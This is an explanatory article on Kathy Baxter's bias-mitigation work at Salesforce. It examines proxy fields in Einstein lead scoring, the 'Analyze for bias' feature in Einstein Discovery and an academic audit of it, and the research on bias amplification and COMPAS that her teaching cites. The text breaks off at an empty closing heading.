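# Kathy Baxter on bias mitigation in Salesforce Einstein products

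## Baxter's role and two sources of bias removed from Einstein

Kathy Baxter is a vice president and principal architect for responsible AI at Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management software that businesses use to keep their contacts, sales and support records. In 2016 Salesforce introduced predictive features under the brand name Einstein. If a company's past records reflect favouritism towards some group of people, predictive software that learns from them will usually reproduce it when it scores new people. Since 2018 Baxter's job has been to help the people who build Einstein, and the customers who use it, find and reduce such bias.

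The World Economic Forum's short profile *Kathy Baxter* lists a bachelor's degree in applied psychology and a master's in engineering psychology from the Georgia Institute of Technology, then jobs at Google, eBay and Oracle as a user experience researcher, studying how people use products. She also co-wrote two editions of a guide to user experience research methods.

Baxter was still doing user research at Salesforce when she began helping the Einstein teams spot ethical risks. According to Salesforce's article *How Salesforce Infuses Ethics into its AI*, chief executive Marc Benioff's promise of AI that customers could trust inspired her to start. In 2018 she wrote a job description for a role dedicated to this work and soon held it. The Female Quotient's profile *Kathy Baxter* dates the start to 2016, when Salesforce was developing chatbots and she warned that people could manipulate them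 into producing harmful content. The profile traces the company's Office of Ethical and Humane Use to that warning. Salesforce instead describes how it widened its work on ethics and in 2019 hired Paula Goldman as Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer.

Both profiles now list Baxter as a vice president, but Salesforce's author page still shows an older title, principal architect of ethical AI practice.

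### What Einstein predicts

A lead is a person or company that might buy something but has not yet done so. Most sales teams have more leads than they can telephone, so Einstein Lead Scoring ranks them. Forcetalks' *Get Smart with Salesforce Einstein*, which reproduces teaching text from Trailhead, Salesforce's free online learning platform, describes how the software analyses a company's past leads, finds patterns in which ones became customers, and scores each new lead by how well it matches those patterns. Sales staff then sort the list by score and start at the top.

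The history is a table. Each row is one past lead, and each column, which Salesforce calls a field, holds one kind of information, such as job title, industry or postal code. Another field records whether the lead bought. Training a model means searching for the combination of the other fields that would best have predicted that outcome in the old rows. The result is a formula that turns a new lead's fields into a score. Nabar's *Open Sourcing TransmogrifAI* describes the automated machine-learning library that Salesforce built for such tables and used to help power Einstein. Because much of this process runs without a human analyst, someone has to decide in advance which fields to leave out.

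Some columns are obvious candidates for removal because they record a protected class, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which US law restricts decisions in areas like hiring and lending. A lender that left race out of its model would still have to worry about proxy variables, which are fields that correlate with a sensitive field closely enough to stand in for it. Postal code is the standard example, because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. A model that gives weight to postal code can turn down a Black family with a high income even if it has no field for race.

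### The first name "John"

Salesforce found a proxy of this kind in its own lead scoring. The company reported in *Ethical AI Can't Wait*, an article from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, that the first name "John" was the number one predictor of a good lead. A first name is a proxy for gender and can also be one for race and country of origin, so the team took names out of the model. The Trailhead text on Forcetalks extends the rule to Opportunity Scoring, which rates deals already under way.

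Salesforce has not said whose sales records these were, how much weight the name carried, or why leads with that name did so well. The following invented example uses numbers to show one plausible explanation.

A software firm has records of 1,000 past leads, half men and half women, all equally interested in the product. Leads buy 30% of the time when a salesperson follows up and 5% of the time otherwise. But the sales staff followed up with 80% of the men and only 40% of the women.

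| Invented example | Leads | Followed up | Sales after follow-up | Sales without follow-up | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 400 | 120 | 5 | 25% |
| Women | 500 | 200 | 60 | 15 | 15% |

The difference between 25% and 15% comes entirely from how the staff behave. But if the table has no column for follow-ups, the software has only names and outcomes to work with, and in that data male names are associated with sales. "John" would score higher than rarer male names simply because the table has forty Johns, enough for a reliable success rate, and only two Everetts. Once the scores are in use, the pattern can reinforce itself, because staff who work from the top of the list will call even more Johns, and next year's records will include those sales.

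Deleting the name field helps because it guarantees that two leads who match on every remaining field receive the same score, whether the name is John or Joan. But the outcome column still records 125 sales to men and 75 to women, and the model will attribute part of that difference to any other field that varies with gender.

Job title can stand in for gender after the gender field is deleted. Suppose that half of the firm's leads are IT directors, 80% of them men, that the other half are human resources directors, 80% of them women, and that the staff chose whom to follow up purely by gender. The IT directors will then have bought at a rate of 23% and the HR directors at 17%. A model that uses only job title will assign those rates as scores. The average man will score 21.8 and the average woman 18.2, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.6. Adding industry, department and past purchases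 can widen the gap again, because the better the remaining fields jointly predict gender, the less the deletion achieves. The deletion also lowers the score of a man in human resources from 25 to 17, because he shares a job title with women whom the staff neglected.

The example also complicates Salesforce's claim, made under the heading "Bias is error", that removing bias makes AI more accurate. Tested against the firm's old records, the model without names would look *less* accurate, because names help predict who bought in a period when staff ignored most of the women. The improvement would show only later, when someone calls the women whom the old scores had ranked low and finds that 30% of them buy. Salesforce's claim can still be right about the future, but a test on historical data would not reveal it.

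Checking for leftover proxies requires some record of gender. This is one reason Salesforce's article recommends collecting sensitive data for analysis while keeping it out of decisions, and one reason Einstein Discovery, which customers use to build their own models, checks for proxies automatically.

### From demographics to behaviour in Marketing Cloud

While removing a column was enough to change lead scoring, Marketing Cloud Einstein, the AI features in Salesforce's marketing product, needed a different rule for choosing an audience. Salesforce reports that its ethics teams worked with the product team to move from targeting by demographic group to targeting by interests and behaviour. It gives the example of a makeup advertisement. More women than men may buy makeup, but a campaign aimed only at women is unfair and loses sales because it leaves out men who buy or wear makeup, along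 with transgender and non-binary customers. Behaviour here means people's recorded interactions with a company. For example, Salesforce engineers list the rates at which a person opens and clicks on marketing emails among the inputs to Einstein Behavior Scoring, a related tool.

The new rule fixes the exclusion because a man who has bought lipstick can now receive the advertisement. However, researchers who study online advertising have good evidence that the audience as a whole may not become more mixed.

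In the best-known experiment, reported in *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook advertisements for cosmetics and for bodybuilding. Both had the same budget and bidding strategy and targeted American adults of any gender. Facebook delivered the cosmetics advertisement to an audience that was over 90% women and the bodybuilding one to an audience that was on average over 75% men. Most of the effect came from the picture. Even when the researchers made the pictures 98% transparent, so that they looked like blank white squares, and targeted all US users, the audience was roughly 60% men for stereotypically male images and 45% men for stereotypically female ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, which suggests that Facebook classified the images automatically.

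A mostly female audience for cosmetics ads could simply reflect who wants the product, but the skew in the same study's job ads is harder to dismiss. With identical targeting, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90% men, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% women.

Facebook's system has changed since then. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. While an advertisement runs, this software compares the gender and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts the bids to bring the two closer. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same advertisements with and without the system and found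 that it reduced the skew but raised what advertisers paid per person reached. Meta applies it to housing, employment and credit, so a makeup campaign would not ordinarily go through it.

The newest study examines targeting closer to the kind Salesforce adopted. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency set no demographic targets and chose its audience by location and by search terms, which are about as direct a signal of interest as a marketer can get. It ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024 that differed only in their goal. Google's software optimized one for clicks and the other for conversions, which here meant a further click on the agency's own website.

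In the campaign for clicks, 55% of the views went to people whom Google had labelled male, counting only those with a male or female label, and the skew towards men persisted over the 31 weeks. In the campaign for conversions, the figure was 48.6%, and it varied from week to week without consistently favouring either gender. Corpus and Koenecke could not see how Google's auction worked, but they suggest the likely reason is that men clicked on the advertisement more often, so software that maximises clicks gets more of them by showing it to men. If that is right, a marketer who drops demographic targeting still influences the gender mix when choosing what the software should maximise.

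Their remedy is hard to reconcile with Salesforce's, because they had to put gender back into the targeting to get closer to an even audience. They split the budget between separate campaigns for men and women, which lowered the male share of views in the click campaign from 55% to 52.2% but raised the price per view. A cheaper version that also included people without a gender label lowered the share only to 54.7%.

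None of these researchers tested Marketing Cloud Einstein, and their percentages apply to ad auctions on Facebook and Google. Some of the skew in those auctions arises because advertisers competing for certain users drive up the price of reaching them, which would not happen when a company emails its own customers. But differences in how often groups click would affect the results of any software that ranks people by how likely they are to click. It seems fair to credit Salesforce with ending a deliberate exclusion, but also to doubt that the change alone produces a balanced audience.

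### The checks behind the changes

Salesforce describes two internal procedures meant to catch such problems before they reach customers. One is consequence scanning, in which a product team tries to foresee a planned feature's unintended outcomes and works out how to limit the harm. Salesforce says that all of its product teams have adopted the exercise. It requires no data, only people willing to ask questions such as who would never see an advertisement aimed at women.

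The Data Science Review Board, run by leaders from research and data science, reviews models from prototype to finished product. It helps judge whether the team has removed bias from the training data and where unintended bias may have entered. Reviewers ought to notice a first name at the top of a list of predictors. However, Salesforce does not say that either procedure uncovered the "John" problem or prompted the change in Marketing Cloud.

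Salesforce does not appear to have published a before-and-after measurement of either change. For lead scoring, that would mean comparing the average scores of men and women with and without the name field, and calling a sample of low-scoring leads to see who buys. For Marketing Cloud, it would mean reporting the makeup of the same campaign's audience under the old and new rules.

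## How Einstein Discovery flags sensitive and proxy fields

Salesforce could take first names out of lead scoring because it had built that model itself. Customers who use Einstein Discovery train models on their own tables, so Salesforce cannot decide in advance which fields are safe. Instead, it warns the admin, the customer's employee who configures Salesforce and chooses the fields.

### From a pop-up to a checkbox

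In April 2019 Salesforce (2019) announced Protected Fields, a pop-up alert that was then in pilot. Salesforce gave the example of an admin who wants to avoid racial bias but includes ZIP code without realising that it correlates with race. CRN's *Salesforce's Latest Einstein Upgrades Empower Developers To Deliver Custom AI*, which quotes the Salesforce executive Marco Casalaina, describes the feature as stronger, with customers able to exclude a protected field and eliminate any results that correlate with it.

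Salesforce's release notes for Summer '19 (2019) have a section on "Bias Protection" in Einstein Discovery. Nextview Consulting's *Nextview Release Paper* (2019) describes the new feature as a notice that important data may be biased, with an option to exclude the field. In the Summer '20 notes, Salesforce (2020) introduced a checkbox labeled "This variable contains sensitive data". Ticking it put a shield on the field and let the admin filter the tool's findings by it. Those notes do not mention proxies, but *Einstein Discovery* (2020), a review of the release by the consultancy Atrium, says that the checkbox covered both disparate impact and proxies for sensitive fields.

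The label later became "Analyze for bias". The latest dated account of the feature's use is in *Leveraging CRM Insights* (Gonçalves, 2024), a master's dissertation at the University of Porto. Salesforce's undated training material also covers the feature but does not show whether customers can still use it in late 2026.

### What the admin does

Salesforce's *Use Einstein Discovery to Detect and Prevent Bias in Models* uses the training example of a company that wants fewer late payments. The admin opens the settings for postal code, ticks "Analyze for bias" and trains the model. Einstein Discovery then reports on disparate impact, meaning a marked difference between groups in how often an outcome occurs, and lists other fields that correlate with postal code.

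To measure disparate impact, the software uses the postal code with the highest rate of late payment as its reference group. It divides each other postal code's rate by the reference group's rate to get an adverse ratio, and highlights ratios under 80%. In the example, 75% of customers in postal code A pay late and 45% in postal code B. B's ratio is 45/75, or 60%, so the graph highlights it.

The list of correlated fields shows Account Name as a 90% proxy for postal code, which is unsurprising because a business account usually has one address. Salesforce infers that many of the postal codes with the worst records look bad because each is associated with a single account. Deleting postal code alone would therefore achieve little. Deleting both fields could prevent the model from using a customer's own payment record, which is fair to consider, because the account name may be the model's only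 link to it.

The software leaves that choice to the admin, which is a weaker arrangement than the automatic elimination CRN described, but there is a good reason for it. In its article on Baxter's work, Salesforce contrasts a college admissions office that has a mandate to admit in-state students with a bank deciding on loans. ZIP code may help the college identify local applicants, but at the bank it could produce bias against applicants of a certain race. The correlation between ZIP code and race could be identical in both sets of data, so no calculation on the data would separate the cases. Even the college should hesitate to use ZIP code, because it only needs to know the applicant's state, and a state field would provide that without also revealing the neighbourhood.

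The last step is a model card, a short document that states a model's intended use, training data, performance and limits. Einstein Discovery fills in statistics such as the model's quality ratings and each field's correlation with the outcome, and puts the disparate impact graph under "Ethical Considerations". The admin can add which fields they dropped and why. Baxter says in the same Salesforce article that her goal is to be as transparent as possible about how a model was built. The card serves that goal only if the admin adds information to it, because the finished version omits any blank entries. Salesforce has also begun publishing cards for its own global models, which it trains on data from multiple sources for many customers to use.

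### What the ratio can and cannot detect

In the invoice example, the graph highlights postal code B, even though its customers pay on time more often than those in postal code A. If the company uses the predictions to demand payment in advance, customers in A are at a disadvantage. Counting on-time payments instead makes B the reference group and gives A a ratio of 25/55, or 45%, so the warning applies to A.

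In that case, the choice of outcome changes only which group is highlighted. When the outcome is rare, the choice can also determine whether a warning appears. Suppose 5% of customers in group A and 2% in group B pay late.

| Outcome counted | Postal code A | Postal code B | Adverse ratio | Under 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, Salesforce's figures | 75% | 45% | 60% for B | Yes |
| On-time payment, same customers | 25% | 55% | 45% for A | Yes |
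| Late payment, invented lower rates | 5% | 2% | 40% for B | Yes |
| On-time payment, same customers | 95% | 98% | 97% for A | No |

In the lower-rate case, an admin gets a warning when predicting late payment but not when predicting on-time payment from the same records.

The 80% threshold comes from US employment law, which leaves less choice about which outcome to compare. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978, federal agencies compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups for something they want, such as a job or promotion. Agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, because a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically significant, a larger one may not count if the numbers are small, and an employer can defend a test by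 showing that it is job-related. Salesforce therefore overstates the rule when it tells customers that regulated industries "require" a ratio of at least 80%.

Federal enforcement has also weakened since Salesforce built the feature. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its lending rules, and the housing department moved in January 2026 to drop its own rule. Workers can still sue their employers over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Some states also have their own laws.

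Salesforce also claims that disparate impact in the data means the data reflects discriminatory practices, but the arithmetic does not support this. Unlike a hiring rate, which records what an employer did, a late-payment rate records what customers did. The gap between A and B could come from one large account with cash-flow trouble, or from chance. If two postal codes have ten customers each, and four pay late in one and three in the other, the ratio is 75% and the software highlights a difference of one customer. A field with hundreds of postal codes will contain many such pairs. Discrimination remains a possible explanation, but someone has to find out why the rates differ.

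### Past outcomes and predictions

The rates in the invoice example describe past payments, and a model's predictions can be much more lopsided. A model that uses only postal code and predicts "late" whenever the chance of late payment exceeds 50% would label every customer in A as late and nobody in B. The ratio would fall from 60% in the historical data to zero in the predictions.

If the admin deletes postal code and Account Name, the historical ratio stays at 60% because past payments don't change. To learn whether the deletion helped, the admin has to compare the new predictions across postal codes.

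Salesforce's tutorial for another product, *Einstein Prediction Builder*, includes a check of this kind. A fictional admin called Claire, who co-owns a game shop, builds a model to choose which customers to email about a new board game. She removes the gender field. She also removes a field that records whether a customer has changed their name, because her business partner knows that most who do are women who have married. After training, she sees that the model uses ZIP code and removes that too, since location is irrelevant to an email and ZIP code is closely related to race. She then plans a regular report that compares the model's results by gender.

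Claire finds her proxies through conversation and judgement, without a correlation list. A list might have caught the name-change field without her partner's help, but it would not have shown that an email campaign doesn't need location. The tutorial also describes some differences between groups as harmless. In its example, a model for marketing a women's vitamin may reasonably be more accurate for women, but the same discrepancy would be unfair in a model that sets starting salaries.

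### The Porto audit

Gonçalves tested the checkbox on a public dataset of 32,560 people from the 1994 US census. Her models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Since 24% of the people did, a model that always predicted "no" would be right 76% of the time.

She ticked "Analyze for bias" for all 14 input fields and trained a model with each of four algorithms, then did the same with every box unticked. One of the algorithms, a generalised linear model, adds up a weight for each field. The other three combine many decision trees, which are sequences of branching rules.

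| Algorithm | Accuracy, boxes ticked | Accuracy, boxes unticked | Bias alerts when ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 80.1% | 80.1% | 4 |
| Gradient boosting | 80.2% | 80.2% | 4 |
| XGBoost | 80.4% | 80.4% | None |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 79.3% | 4 |

Ticking the boxes hardly affected accuracy, and Gonçalves concluded that the feature only diagnoses bias. With the boxes unticked, she got no bias alerts.

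The four alerts always flagged the same fields: age, years of education, weekly working hours and "final weight", a census figure for how many people each row represents. Sex, race and native country never triggered an alert. Gonçalves found this paradoxical, because education and hours are reasonable grounds for predicting income. She argued that the alerts were not really about fairness.

The most troubling result is that Einstein did not flag sex. In this census table, about 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, so the women's rate was roughly 36% of the men's, and a check on past outcomes should have flagged it. A check on predictions probably should have too. Einstein let Gonçalves inspect 100 sample predictions from the XGBoost model, and none of the women in the sample were predicted to earn more than $50,000.

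The four flagged fields account for 100% of the total importance that Einstein reported for the linear model, so the software may raise alerts only for fields that carry weight in the model. If so, the lack of an alert for sex would mean that the model made little direct use of that field, but it would not show how women fared.

XGBoost may have produced no alerts because the software calculates or reports them differently for that algorithm. This seems at least as likely as Gonçalves's reading, which was that XGBoost treats groups more equally. The alerts cannot depend only on the past incomes in the table, because those are the same whichever algorithm the admin picks. XGBoost is also unlikely to have made equal predictions across age groups, since age was still its top predictor and only 0.5% of people aged 17 to 22 earned more than $50,000, against 40% of those aged 45 to 50. An admin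 who switched algorithms to clear the warnings might have changed very little for the people in the table.

When an alert appeared, users could exclude the field or ignore the alert. Gonçalves excluded age from two models, as Einstein advised. In the first, simpler model, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.8%, but she had also accepted a suggestion to regroup working hours, so the gain may have come from that. In a later model, excluding age lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and the F1 score by 10.9 points. The F1 score combines the share of high earners a model finds with the share of its high-income predictions that are correct. She judged age too important to drop. She also tried regrouping years of education in several ways, but the alert for that field remained.

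Einstein also has an automated mode that selects the fields. It chose 13 of the table's 15 columns and ticked the bias check for none of them. Baxter has said she wants product teams to ask how to make it "as hard – or even impossible" for customers to do the wrong thing. By that standard, the bias check is a weak safeguard, because it stays off until someone who already suspects a problem turns it on.

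Gonçalves then trained models outside Salesforce that were more accurate than Einstein, reaching 86.8% with XGBoost and 86.4% with random forest. She suggested that Einstein might be giving up some accuracy to reduce bias, or that its settings might be too general. Her own results count against the first explanation, since turning the bias check on and off made almost no difference. The outside models also relied heavily on capital gains, which never appeared among Einstein's top predictors. Both outside models got the worst possible score on a fairness test, a ratio of zero between the least and most favoured groups. This is weak evidence of unfairness because she combined age, race, sex and native country, which splits the table into many tiny groups, and a group of one person can only have a rate of 0% or 100%.

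She concluded that the feature sometimes seemed like an afterthought, that it could not tell sensitive fields from ordinary ones, and that Einstein Discovery was "not yet robust enough" to detect sensitive data in tables from outside Salesforce. She was more lenient about the predictions, writing that sex affected them because of the actual incomes in the training data, not because of discrimination. That defence is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the checkbox, which Salesforce offers because models can learn bias from historical data.

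This is one master's dissertation on one table of census records, which are three decades old and very different from the sales and service data that Einstein Discovery normally handles. The consultancy Deloitte, where two of the three supervisors worked, provided access to Salesforce. Gonçalves reports results only for disparate impact, which leaves the proxy flags untested. Her table would have suited such a test well because its "relationship" field includes the values "husband" and "wife", which a working proxy check should connect with sex.

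## The kinds of bias in Baxter's articles and the Trailhead course

Admins need some idea of how bias gets into a model to decide which fields to check. Baxter began teaching this before ethics was her job. She wrote a two-part article on the subject for Salesforce, *How to Build Ethics into AI* (2018). In the second part, published that April, she divides bias into five kinds.

Baxter credits the list to Microsoft's Inclusive Design team. *In Pursuit of Inclusive AI*, the team's primer by Chou, Ibars and Murillo, explains each kind of bias with a scene from childhood. Its example of confirmation bias is a boy who gets one toy dinosaur and then keeps getting dinosaurs for years because his family has decided that he loves them. Baxter kept the five names but changed most of the examples.

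| Kind | Baxter's definition | Her example | Her remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The data over- or underrepresents a group | Image searches for "3 black teens" gave mostly mug shots, and for "3 white teens" mostly stock photos | Find out who is missing, then rebalance the data or train separate models for different groups |
| Association | The training data perpetuates and magnifies a stereotype | Photos of cooking that mostly show women | Edit stereotyped data and labels, correct the model and keep checking its results |
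| Confirmation | The system reinforces preconceptions about a person or group | COMPAS, software that some US courts use to predict reoffending | Test the results, find the factors behind the bias and remove them |
| Automation | The system forces the majority's values on a minority | A beauty contest with an AI judge and almost no winners who weren't white | Ask users if they would judge the same way, and let them undo the result |
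| Interaction | People skew a system by using it or by deliberately influencing it | Inspirobot, whose "inspirational" quotes are often cruel | Imagine possible abuses in advance and weed out bad data |

The remedies for dataset bias are the most technical. One is cost-sensitive learning, which makes mistakes on a rare group count for more during training, so a model cannot do well by ignoring that group. Another is path-specific counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a model would have judged a woman the same way if she had been a man, changing only the effects of gender that someone has declared unfair. The method cannot determine which effects are unfair, so an employer would have to decide, for example, whether a difference in degree subject is a fair reason for a difference in score.

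Inspirobot is an odd example of interaction bias, because its creator blames what the bot finds on the web rather than tampering. In the podcast interview *Ethical AI with Kathy Baxter* (Salesforce, 2023), Baxter gave a clearer example, the Microsoft chatbot Tay, which Twitter users deliberately taught to repeat hateful messages in 2016.

### The Trailhead module

*Responsible Creation of Artificial Intelligence* is a beginners' module of about 45 minutes that Salesforce added to Trailhead in May 2019 and still includes in its learning paths. Baxter's influence is obvious, since much of the text follows her 2018 article, including the beauty contest and the cooking photos. Salesforce's author page also lists the launch announcement under her name. But the lessons themselves have no byline, and in the podcast she said only "We have a Trailhead", so the module is best treated as Salesforce's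 work.

Salesforce's announcement, *Beyond the Algorithm*, is written for everyone involved in making AI systems, including designers and writers. Techzine reported that Baxter described the audience more narrowly to ZDNet, as employees, customers and partners who work with Einstein. In *Salesforce.com Asks AI-Curious Customers to First Invest in an Ethical Groundwork*, the industry analyst B. Shimmin thought it unusual for a vendor to ask developers to slow down. He also warned that self-service AI tools were exposing companies to legal risks they had not anticipated.

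The first unit, *Understand the Ethical Use of Technology*, defines bias and fairness and gives a question for people in each job to ask. Engineers, for instance, should ask what failsafes they can build. Salesforce also suggests "ethical bounties", which reward employees who report a harmful feature or decision.

The second unit, Salesforce's *Recognize Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, covers Baxter's five kinds of bias with gentler examples. It drops COMPAS and uses toy shops to illustrate both association and confirmation bias. It also adds a lesson on two types of error and two more kinds of bias. One is survivorship bias, which comes from studying only those who got through a selection, as when a hiring director judges a university by the graduates still on the payroll and forgets those the company rejected or dismissed.

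Societal bias reproduces the results of past prejudice, and the example is redlining. In the 1930s, US federal housing officials colour-coded neighbourhoods by risk, marking the supposedly hazardous ones in red. Banks often denied cheap home loans to minority residents of those areas. Congress banned housing discrimination in 1968, but by then the policy had helped shape who lived where and how much property they owned. A postal code can therefore still indicate race, which is why Baxter told the podcast's listeners not to use it.

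The unit then lists four points at which bias can enter:

- **Assumptions.** Before any data exists, a team decides what to build and for whom.
- **Training data.** A company that has always hired from the same universities will teach its software to prefer them.
- **The model.** Someone chooses its factors, which may include race or a proxy for it.
- **Human intervention, or the lack of it.** People edit data and labels, respond to recommendations, or leave a flawed model alone.

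### What learners should do about bias

"You can't magically de-bias your training data," Salesforce warns in *Remove Bias from Your Data and Algorithms*, the third unit of the course. The team starts with a premortem, a meeting to imagine that the project has failed and ask why, so that people can voice doubts before the plan is fixed. The team then looks for groups missing from the data and for "unknown unknowns", which are wrong predictions that the model makes with high confidence. A reviewer who checks only uncertain predictions will miss these errors.

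The next steps are to clean the data, test the system before release and check it periodically afterwards. Salesforce compares data to something with a half-life, because both the inputs and people's values change. It recommends paying members of affected communities to review the system and letting individuals correct their data or opt out.

Most of this is sensible, but two of the instructions can work against the rest. One is that learners should "address" outliers, but when a table has few members of some group, those members may be the outliers. Salesforce also repeats Baxter's suggestion to use different algorithms for different groups. A US lender generally can't do that by race or sex, because it would have to choose the algorithm based on the applicant's protected class.

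### The cautious bank

The lesson on error uses the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. A false positive, or type 1 error, is an applicant who is predicted to repay but defaults. A false negative, or type 2 error, is an applicant who is predicted to default but would have repaid. Salesforce notes that banks tend towards false negatives, and hypothetical numbers illustrate why.

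Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 800 of them would repay it. The bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. Its model sorts applicants by their chance of repaying: 400 people at 95%, 300 at 85%, 200 at 65% and 100 at 35%.

| Invented example: who gets a loan | False positives | False negatives | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 65% or above | 135 | 35 | $90,000 |
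| Everyone at 85% or above | 65 | 165 | $310,000 |
| Only those at 95% | 20 | 420 | $280,000 |

One default cancels the profit on five good loans, so lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above five in six, or about 83%. Raising the cut-off from 65% to 85% prevents 70 defaults and leaves the bank $220,000 better off, but it also turns away 130 more people who would have repaid.

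Those people may not be a random sample. Suppose 200 of the 800 reliable applicants are immigrants with short credit histories, which tend to put them in the lower bands. If the bank refuses 90 of them and 75 of the other 600, a reliable immigrant has a 45% chance of refusal, compared with 12.5% for any other reliable applicant.

The bank cannot detect this problem from its own records, because they show its 65 defaults but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it trains the next model only on customers who got loans, it adds survivorship bias.

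### The cooking photographs

Baxter's article and the Trailhead module both describe a photo dataset with 33% more women than men in cooking scenes, and an algorithm that "amplified that bias to 68%". The figures come from *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to label the activity in a picture and who was doing it.

The two percentages are gaps in percentage points. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images and women in 67%, a gap of about 33 points before rounding. In the model's predictions, men fell to 16% and women rose to 84%, a gap of 68 points. So the training images had twice as many women as men, not a third more, and the predictions had about five times as many. Baxter's wording follows the paper's abstract, which is equally imprecise.

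Guessing alone can produce a shift of this size. If a model could tell the cook's gender in only half the pictures and answered "woman" in the rest, the share of cooks it labeled as men would drop from 33% to 16.5%. This would happen even though "woman" was the most accurate guess available each time.

Cooking was also an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Baxter's claim that systems trained on biased data "will amplify those biases" is therefore too strong. There is better support for her argument that a company cannot defend a skewed dataset merely because it reflects reality, since the model may not reproduce that reality accurately.

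She also pointed to a fix from the same paper. Zhao and colleagues constrained the model's predictions as a whole, so that the gender ratio for each activity stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, but it raised the share of men for cooking only from 16% to 20%. Matching the training data exactly would have raised it to 33%. Under the definition in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), removing amplification still leaves a model with the bias in its training data.

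Baxter's other remedy, editing the data, is less reliable than it sounds. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), researchers balanced a training set so that men and women appeared equally often with each label, but the models amplified gender bias as much as before. They attributed this to the many unlabelled details in pictures that correlate with gender, which nobody can fully balance.

Later experiments in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) linked the strength of bias amplification to a model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and to the amount of training data. Amplification appeared mainly when the model could recognise group membership more easily than the class it had to predict.

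Some apparent amplification comes from a poor comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. The model seemed to amplify the gender skew of 62 occupations by an average of 12.6 percentage points. But people tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected. They did so in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics, while the test prompts never mentioned gender. When the researchers compared the output only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and left gender out, amplification fell to about 4 points.

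Current image generators differ widely in gender bias. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared their output with labour statistics instead of training data. Gen-4 exaggerated the gender skew of US occupations by 44%, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it. Gender bias also depends on the task. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) showed that gendered examples in a prompt skew a model's captions and pronouns but not its answers to questions about a picture.

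### COMPAS and the untrained crowd

Baxter's evidence for confirmation bias includes a study in which untrained online workers predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. She says the workers were 67% accurate using six factors, while COMPAS was 65% accurate using 157. The accuracy figures are right, but Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) gives the numbers of factors as seven and 137. The 67% is the accuracy of the workers' pooled answers; individually they averaged 62%.

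The number of factors COMPAS uses is disputed. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reported that a simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. If so, the score uses far fewer than 137 inputs, but that does not make it more accurate.

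In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But the workers in the original experiment had learned after every guess whether they were right, which judges do not. Lin and colleagues also tried three other sets of cases, and the algorithms were more accurate in all of them. For violent reoffending, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people without feedback 60%.

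Only 11% of those defendants were rearrested for violence, so a rule that predicted no violent rearrests would also be right 89% of the time. A better test is how well each method ranks people by risk. In one state, the half of offenders that human judges rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The half rated riskiest by LSI-R, another commercial tool, included 74%.

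Baxter relied on the news organisation ProPublica for information about racial bias, which is a separate matter from accuracy. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label, while white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to get a low-risk label.

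The company answered that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true. For example, one group of 100 defendants might include 50 future reoffenders, and another group of 100 might include 25. If the software catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, it flags 50 people in the first group and 25 in the second. Those flagged include 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, and 10 of the 75 in the second. The false positive rates are therefore 40% and 13%. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that an imperfect tool cannot equalise all of these measures when the groups' rates of reoffending differ.

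So Baxter's instruction to find the biasing factors and remove them may not close the gap. The two studies she cites also did not show a "runaway feedback loop", the mechanism that would make this a case of confirmation bias. The better argument for a loop is that the data records arrests rather than crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, residents will have more arrests on file, and their scores will rise.

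### Where the categories blur

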